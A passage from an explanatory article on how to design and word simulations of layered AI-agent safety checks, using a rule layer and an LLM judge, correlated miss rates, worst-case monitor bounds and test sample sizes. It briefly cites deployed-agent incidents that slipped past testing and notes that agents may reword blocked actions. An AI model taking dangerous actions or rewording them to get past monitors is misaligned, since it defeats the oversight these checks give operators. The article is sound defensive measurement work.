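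These tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Anthropic later found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. Three cases are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they show the need to check that a layer is switched on before assuming it will catch anything.

Searches for real failures can also miss some. Anthropic found three incidents when it first searched about 141,000 records, but that search had overlooked a set of records containing a fourth. A later scan of 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic's testing before release had not anticipated any of the four, and the company says that building tests that are representative of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

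Structural faults can be much more mundane. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs from a hand-built benchmark for teams of agents, not from live deployments. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding program then delivered a final answer that no agent had written. A simulation in which every answer comes from an agent would have to count those 26 answers as agents' mistakes, and a designer might then try to fix the problem with a better model.

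### The missing track record

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no simulation of an LLM safety architecture that used assumed error rates and was later compared with production records. The search used only one query, so it may have missed such comparisons, and a company could have made one without publishing it.

The closest match was *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank tests changes to its customer-service agent. The bank runs the real agent in simulated conversations, with invented responses from any tool that would otherwise change a customer's records. These tests exposed failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software for reading the agent's tool requests. A simulation with assumed error rates would have included these faults only if its author had already thought of them. Nubank uses the results to decide which versions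 to try on live customers, not as forecasts of how they will perform in production.

Comparisons between these simulations and deployment may be lacking because people mostly assume error rates for systems that nobody has built, while an organisation with a system in production can measure the rates instead. Without such comparisons, a study cannot at present cite the method's past accuracy as a reason to believe its numbers. It cannot rely on the successes of neighbouring methods either, because Williams and colleagues ran the actual model, and Watts and Sokol measured their judges on the same prompts that they went on to test. The lack of comparisons is not evidence that the simulations are wrong, but it does mean that nobody knows how often they are.

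A useful first comparison might need only about 200 dangerous actions. If two judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions, both would miss the same action 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 4.9% of the time with the correlation in Yang's data. Among 200 dangerous actions, about 2 would take effect in the first case and about 10 in the second, which is usually enough of a difference to tell which prediction is closer. But if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, those 200 would be spread over two million actions, and someone would have to find all of them, including the ones that took effect.

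## Designing a simulation that supports its claim

A simulation method with no track record can still support a claim if the claim goes no further than the inputs justify. The procedure has seven steps: stating the claim and the decision it serves, measuring the error rates that matter most, assigning ranges to the other inputs, varying how strongly the components' failures are correlated, reporting the input values at which the conclusion reverses, predicting the result of a small test on real models before running it, and wording the conclusion to match the findings.

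All seven use the same example. An agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, and 100 of them (1%) are dangerous. A rule layer misses 13% of the dangerous actions and an LLM judge misses 10%. Either can block an action. If their errors are independent, 1.3% of the dangerous actions get past both, so an average of 1.3 a day take effect.

### State the claim and the decision it serves

"The architecture is safe" is too vague to check. Suppose that the team running the agent wants to know whether it can leave the agent unattended overnight, and that it can repair the damage from about three dangerous actions a day. The claim is then that no more than three dangerous actions a day take effect on average. (The limit of three is invented, as is the 1%. The two miss rates are close to those that Yang measured.)

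The words "on average" matter because, with an average of 1.3, more than three dangerous actions would still take effect on about 4% of days. If the team could never handle more than three in a day, it would need a stricter claim and probably a different architecture. The claim should also define a miss. Here, an action that the judge refers to a person counts as caught because it stays blocked until morning.

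The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar first step in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance on judging simulation evidence. According to FDA slides, a manufacturer should state the question, then the model's role in answering it, and then the risk that the model leads to a harmful decision. In the slides' example, the question is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected loads, and the answer combines simulation and physical testing. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, so it does not endorse simulations with assumed error rates, but its opening steps apply to them equally well.

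### Measure the rates that matter most

Under independence, the number of dangerous actions that take effect each day is

10,000 × share dangerous × rule layer's miss rate × judge's miss rate.

Doubling any of these inputs doubles the result, so the team should first measure the one most likely to be far from its assumed value. The rule layer's miss rate is a strong candidate because it ranged from 6% to 53% across Yang's three collections. In this example, that range would mean 0.6 to 5.3 dangerous actions a day.

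The team therefore collects 200 dangerous actions of the kinds its own agent proposes and runs the rule layer on them. If the rule layer misses 26, its miss rate is 13%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 18%. Even at 18%, only 1.8 dangerous actions a day would take effect if the layers' errors are independent. Labelling another 200 actions would narrow the interval but not change the decision, so the team should work on something else.

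### Give the other inputs ranges

The team took the judge's 10% error rate from a published test on different actions, and nobody has counted how many of the agent's actions are dangerous. The team could therefore try a range of 5% to 20% for the judge's error rate and 0.5% to 2% for the share of actions that are dangerous. Assuming independence, 0.2 dangerous actions a day take effect with every input at its best value, and 7.2 with every input at its worst.

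If the team draws thousands of random combinations from these ranges, the share that stays below three a day depends on the ranges chosen and is not the probability that the architecture will meet its limit. If every value within each range is equally likely, about 79% of combinations stay below three. Extending the range for the dangerous share to 4% lowers that figure to about 45%, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

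### Vary how far the components fail together

Of 100 dangerous actions, the rule layer misses 13 and the judge misses 10. The team does not yet know how much these misses overlap, so anywhere from 0 to 10 actions could get past both layers. None get past both if the layers miss entirely different actions, and 10 do if the rule layer misses every action the judge misses.

In general, if the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂, then

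max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

The upper bound holds because each layer misses every action that both miss. The lower bound holds because the share missed by at least one layer, p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate, cannot exceed 1. The lower bound becomes useful when both layers are poor. In Yang's test on another team's shell scripts, the rule layer missed 77% and the best judge missed 60%, so at least 37% must have gotten past both.

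To simulate a given overlap, the program can decide first whether the rule layer misses an action, and then use one miss rate for the judge if it did and another if it did not. The two rates must average out to the judge's overall 10%. The values below follow from the correlation formula:

| φ | Judge's miss rate when the rule layer missed | Judge's miss rate when the rule layer caught | Dangerous actions taking effect each day |
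|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 (lowest possible) | 0% | 11.5% | 0 |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 0.17 | 23% | 8% | 3.0 |
| 0.43 | 43% | 5% | 5.6 |
| 0.86 (highest possible) | 77% | 0% | 10 |

Setting φ to 0.43 is a stress test, because that is the median Yang found between two judges, while the median between the rule layer and a judge was about 0.01.

With more than two checks, it is easier to give each dangerous action its own hidden miss rate that applies to every check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* does this and acknowledges that the method is an idealisation, since it ignores any other correlation between particular checks.

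That 2026 paper defines the hidden rates over the generating model's own wrong answers, so a new generating model may need new rates. Correlated errors can make it much more common for all the judges to miss the same action. If five judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions and every pair has a φ of 0.43, all five miss about 1.8% of those actions when the hidden rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. If their errors were independent, all five would miss 0.001%.

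An extra layer lowers the worst-case bound only if it has a lower miss rate than every other layer. Adding a third layer that misses 20% would cut the average from 1.3 a day to 0.26 if the layers' misses were independent, but the worst case would remain 10.

#### Worst-case bounds for a whole agent run

The same reasoning extends to longer chains of events. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that calculates, before a tool call, the highest probability that the call would break a security rule. The monitor represents the run as true-or-false facts connected by logical rules. Each starting fact has a range of probabilities, such as a detector's estimate of how likely a file is to contain personal data. An optimiser then searches all joint distributions consistent with those ranges and rules for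 the one that makes a violation most likely.

In the paper's worked example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive data from the first file survives redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%.

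The worst case is 30%. It occurs if redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive, which contributes 10%, and the second file is sensitive only when the first has not leaked, which adds 20%. A monitor set to block at 30% would stop the message under the worst-case calculation but allow it under a calculation that assumes independence.

With *n* facts, the exact search covers up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is too slow to use during a run. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a faster calculation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that the result is never below the true maximum, but it may be above it, in which case the monitor blocks more than necessary.

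A test on recorded agent runs compared the method with a Monte Carlo simulation that drew every fact independently. The correct decision was to block any run whose exact worst-case probability exceeded a threshold. On one collection of shell commands, the simulation failed to block 30% to 40% of the runs it should have blocked, depending on the threshold, while the new method blocked them all.

Independence explains only part of that gap. The simulation also drew each probability from anywhere in its range, while the worst case uses the upper end. When the researchers set the simulation's probabilities to their upper ends too, it failed to block between 4% and 17%.

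The simulation that assumed independence erred in the other direction when the researchers specified that sensitive files tend to occur together. It overestimated how often merged files are sensitive. A merged file is sensitive if any of its sources is. If two sources are each sensitive 20% of the time, the merged file is sensitive 36% of the time when they are independent, but only 20% of the time when they are always sensitive together. With all the input files positively correlated and the strictest threshold, 39% of that simulation's blocks were unnecessary, compared with 2% for the new method. Assuming independence can therefore make a simulation either too optimistic or too cautious.

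These results test the calculation but do not measure real leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the detector ranges and redaction failure rates at random and took the "correct" decisions from a calculated worst case. For real tools, they recommend measuring failures on labelled examples and using the upper confidence limit. They also assume that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often.

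On long runs, the bound can rise to 100% and become useless. In the agent example, suppose the joint miss rate is known to be 1.3% but nothing is known about how misses on different actions are related. After 77 dangerous actions, less than a day's worth, the probability that at least one has taken effect could be as high as 100%, whereas it would be 63% if the misses were independent.

### Report where the conclusion reverses

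A break-even analysis finds the value of each input at which the decision would change. The team can do this by changing one input at a time and holding the others at their central values:

| Input | Central value | Status | More than three a day take effect if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are dangerous | 1% | Assumed | it exceeds 2.3% |
| Rule layer's miss rate | 13% | Measured | it exceeds 30% |
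| Judge's miss rate | 10% | Borrowed | it exceeds 23% |
| φ between the layers | 0 | Assumed | it exceeds 0.17 |

The first three break-even values lie outside the team's ranges, but 0.17 is well within the possible range of φ. Yang's pooled results for rule-and-judge pairs were all 0.05 or less, but those for cloud and infrastructure actions alone ranged from −0.01 to 0.18. Adding the pack of cloud rules raised the latter to between 0.08 and 0.27, because the judges already caught the additional actions those rules caught. The team's next step is therefore to measure the overlap between the layers.

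Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. For example, if the rule layer misses 20% and φ is 0.1, 3.2 dangerous actions a day take effect even though neither input has reached its break-even value. A graph of the two most uncertain inputs, with a line where the decision changes, would show these combinations.

When a team is choosing between designs, the reversal that matters is a change in their ranking. The share of dangerous actions multiplies the result for every design, so an error in it cannot change which one is best. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same simulator flaw can be harmless for one workload and lead to the wrong choice for another. The researchers altered one calculation at a time in a simulator of computers that serve language models, and built 29 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair had the same candidate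 designs, the same flaw and the same recommendation from the flawed simulator, but the recommendation was right for only one of the two workloads. A team should therefore check for reversals using its own mix of actions, even if another study found the same simplification harmless.

Hwang and colleagues also asked 13 language models to choose the best design in each problem. A model that always accepted the flawed simulator's recommendation would score 50%. Two models did far better, but several others scored close to 50%. Models sometimes recognised the flaw and still chose wrongly. Asking a language model to review a simulation is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the simulation with the doubtful assumption changed.

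#### Naito's analysis of review capacity

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* gives a useful example of reporting inputs that nobody has measured. It concerns institutions such as patent offices, where people must review a growing volume of AI-assisted submissions. If *V* submissions arrive in a period, each needs *L* hours of review, and the reviewers have *C* hours available, proper review requires V × L ≤ C. Naito calls this an "uncalibrated hypothesis".

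Some results follow from the growth assumptions alone. If the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. With load growing at 30% a year and no other growth in capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years, because 1.3^2.6 is about 2.

The simulation compares three strategies. The first only invests in reviewers, by hiring, training and equipping them. The second also limits submissions per person. The third, the full design, keeps that limit and adds a scoring system that penalizes unusually long or complex submissions. Naito assumed that the added controls leave less money for reviewers. To run the simulation, Naito gave almost every input a range instead of a single value and drew 100,000 combinations. The full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with investing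 in reviewers alone, and it did better in 91% of draws. Adding only the limit did not change the median year of overload.

Naito then varied the two inputs for which there is no evidence: how much load the scoring system removes at first, and how long applicants take to learn to evade it. If the effect fades within about six years, the full design does better than investing in reviewers alone in fewer than half of the draws, however strong the effect was at first. If the system initially removes half of the load, the effect has to last about ten years for the full design to do better in at least half of the draws.

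This break-even result is more informative than the 91%. The main analysis drew the fading time evenly from 5 to 50 years, so the effect faded within six years in only about 2% of draws. But Naito thinks applicants might learn to evade the system within one or two years, which is outside that range. Naito says the share of favourable draws "is not evidence that the design works".

Nobody has measured how fast the review time per submission is growing, or shown that the proposed score tracks it, and reporting the inputs openly does not supply that evidence. The simulation draws its inputs independently, and it leaves out applicants packing more into each submission and reviewers missing more errors when overloaded. A break-even analysis varies a model's inputs, so it cannot reveal the effect of anything the model omits. Naito's analysis supports a claim about how long the scoring system would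 have to work under the assumed growth rates, but not a forecast that an institution would gain three years.

### Predict a small test before running it

The team can now run the real rule layer and the real judge on new dangerous actions and count how many get past both. It should write down its predictions first, much as Watts and Sokol calculated failure rates for their voting system before testing it. Otherwise the team could easily find a value of φ that fits the result and present the fit as a prediction.

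For 500 new dangerous actions, the predictions are:

| | Independence | φ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the rule layer | 65 | 65 |
| Missed by the judge | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by both | 6.5 (95% range: 2 to 12) | 28 (95% range: 18 to 38) |

The two ranges for joint misses do not overlap, so the test should clearly favour one assumption if either is about right. The team should compare all three counts. If the rule layer missed 125 actions and the judge missed 26, independence would again give 6.5 joint misses, so comparing only joint misses would not reveal the large errors in the other two counts.

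#### How many dangerous actions a test needs

If the joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *p*:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

Supporting a bound of 1.3% takes about 230 cases without a joint miss, and supporting a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The agent in the example proposes 100 dangerous actions a day, so a rate of 0.01% would mean one taking effect every 100 days, and the agent would need 300 days to propose 30,000. Near-copies of the same command do not count as separate cases, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

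A team should plan for some joint misses. If the true rate is exactly 1.3%, a test of 230 cases will contain about three on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. The team's actual limit is three joint misses a day, or 3% of dangerous actions. With 300 cases, it could claim a rate below 3% with 95% confidence only if it saw three or fewer joint misses, which would happen 45% of the time at a true rate of 1.3%. With 500 cases, it could allow eight, and its chance of being able to make the claim would rise to about 79%.

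Very low failure rates can be estimated with fewer runs when a small subset of inputs accounts for most failures, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports for language models. Suppose that joint misses occur only on one kind of action, which makes up 1% of the dangerous ones. To show that the overall rate is below 0.01%, the team would need to show only that the rate for that kind is below 1%, which takes about 300 cases instead of 30,000. But the team would also need to know that joint misses don't occur on the other 99%, which may be harder to establish.

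#### Why matching past records is not enough

If the architecture is already in use, the team might also check whether the simulation reproduces the architecture's past records. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) show in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* that a simulator can pass this check and still give wrong answers about a changed system. They had language models write simulators of processes such as loan applications and factory production, then used the simulators to answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Simulators written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of their total. In 207 of those cases, the simulator had exactly reproduced the recorded run the question was about.

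Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 came after a change to the probability that a case would take a given route. Those probabilities never varied in the records, so a simulator that ignored them could still match every recorded outcome. In one question about loans, six simulators kept the recorded finishing time of about 13 hours, when the correct answer was about 58 hours. When the researchers added one worker to a process, 47% of the simulators' answers were wrong.

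Most of the errors in the main test came from a single platform for generating simulators, so the underlying problem applies to safety simulations that people write by hand, but these percentages do not. Suppose that the records show 1.3 dangerous actions a day getting past the rule layer and the judge, and that a simulation with independent errors reproduces this exactly. The team then simulates replacing the rule layer with a second judge that also has a 10% miss rate. As in the earlier comparison of these two designs, the simulation predicts a fall to 1.0 a day, but the real figure would rise to 4.9 if the two judges' misses have a φ of 0.43. The team could not have detected this mistake from the records, because the records never included two judges.

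Abdul-Muumin and colleagues caught most of the errors by making small changes whose effects they could work out from the rules. Only 5 wrong answers passed these tests, which also rejected 7% of the correct ones. The team can test its own simulation in the same way. Thirteen dangerous actions a day should take effect if the judge misses everything, and none if it misses nothing. Raising φ should increase the joint misses without changing either layer's own miss rate. The team should also give each simulated action the same random numbers in every design, so that differences between designs do not come from different draws. Such tests can show that the program handles a change as its rules require, but only running both judges on the same actions will show how much their errors overlap.

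### Word the conclusion to match

Suppose that in the team's test, seven of 500 dangerous actions get past both the rule layer and the judge. The team can then write, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of dangerous actions like those tested get past both the rule layer and the judge. If at most 1% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, fewer than three a day will take effect on average."

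The second sentence still needs its "if" because the team has not measured the share of dangerous actions. If that share were 2%, the same test result would be compatible with about five a day. The phrase "like those tested" also excludes attackers who adapt to the checks and agents that reword a blocked action, since the test included neither.

Other kinds of study support different sentences about the same agent:

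| Kind of study | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Simulation with assumed rates and independent errors | "If the layers miss 13% and 10% and err independently, an average of 1.3 dangerous actions a day take effect." |
| The same, with φ varied over its whole range | "If the layers miss 13% and 10%, an average of no more than 10 a day take effect, however their errors overlap." |
| Simulation with a break-even analysis | "With the other inputs at their central values, the average stays below three a day as long as φ is below 0.17." |
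| Each layer measured on separate actions | "On actions like those tested, the joint miss rate is no higher than the lower of the two miss rates, allowing for sampling error." |
| Both layers measured on the same 500 actions, with seven joint misses | "On actions like those tested, the joint miss rate is below 3%, with 95% confidence." |
| Prediction written down first, then confirmed on new actions | "The simulation correctly predicted how often these two layers both miss actions of this kind." |
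| Simulation that reproduces past records | "The simulation matches the architecture as it ran during that period." |
| Dangerous actions planted at random in live use | "During the test, the live architecture missed this share of the kinds of dangerous action that we planted." |
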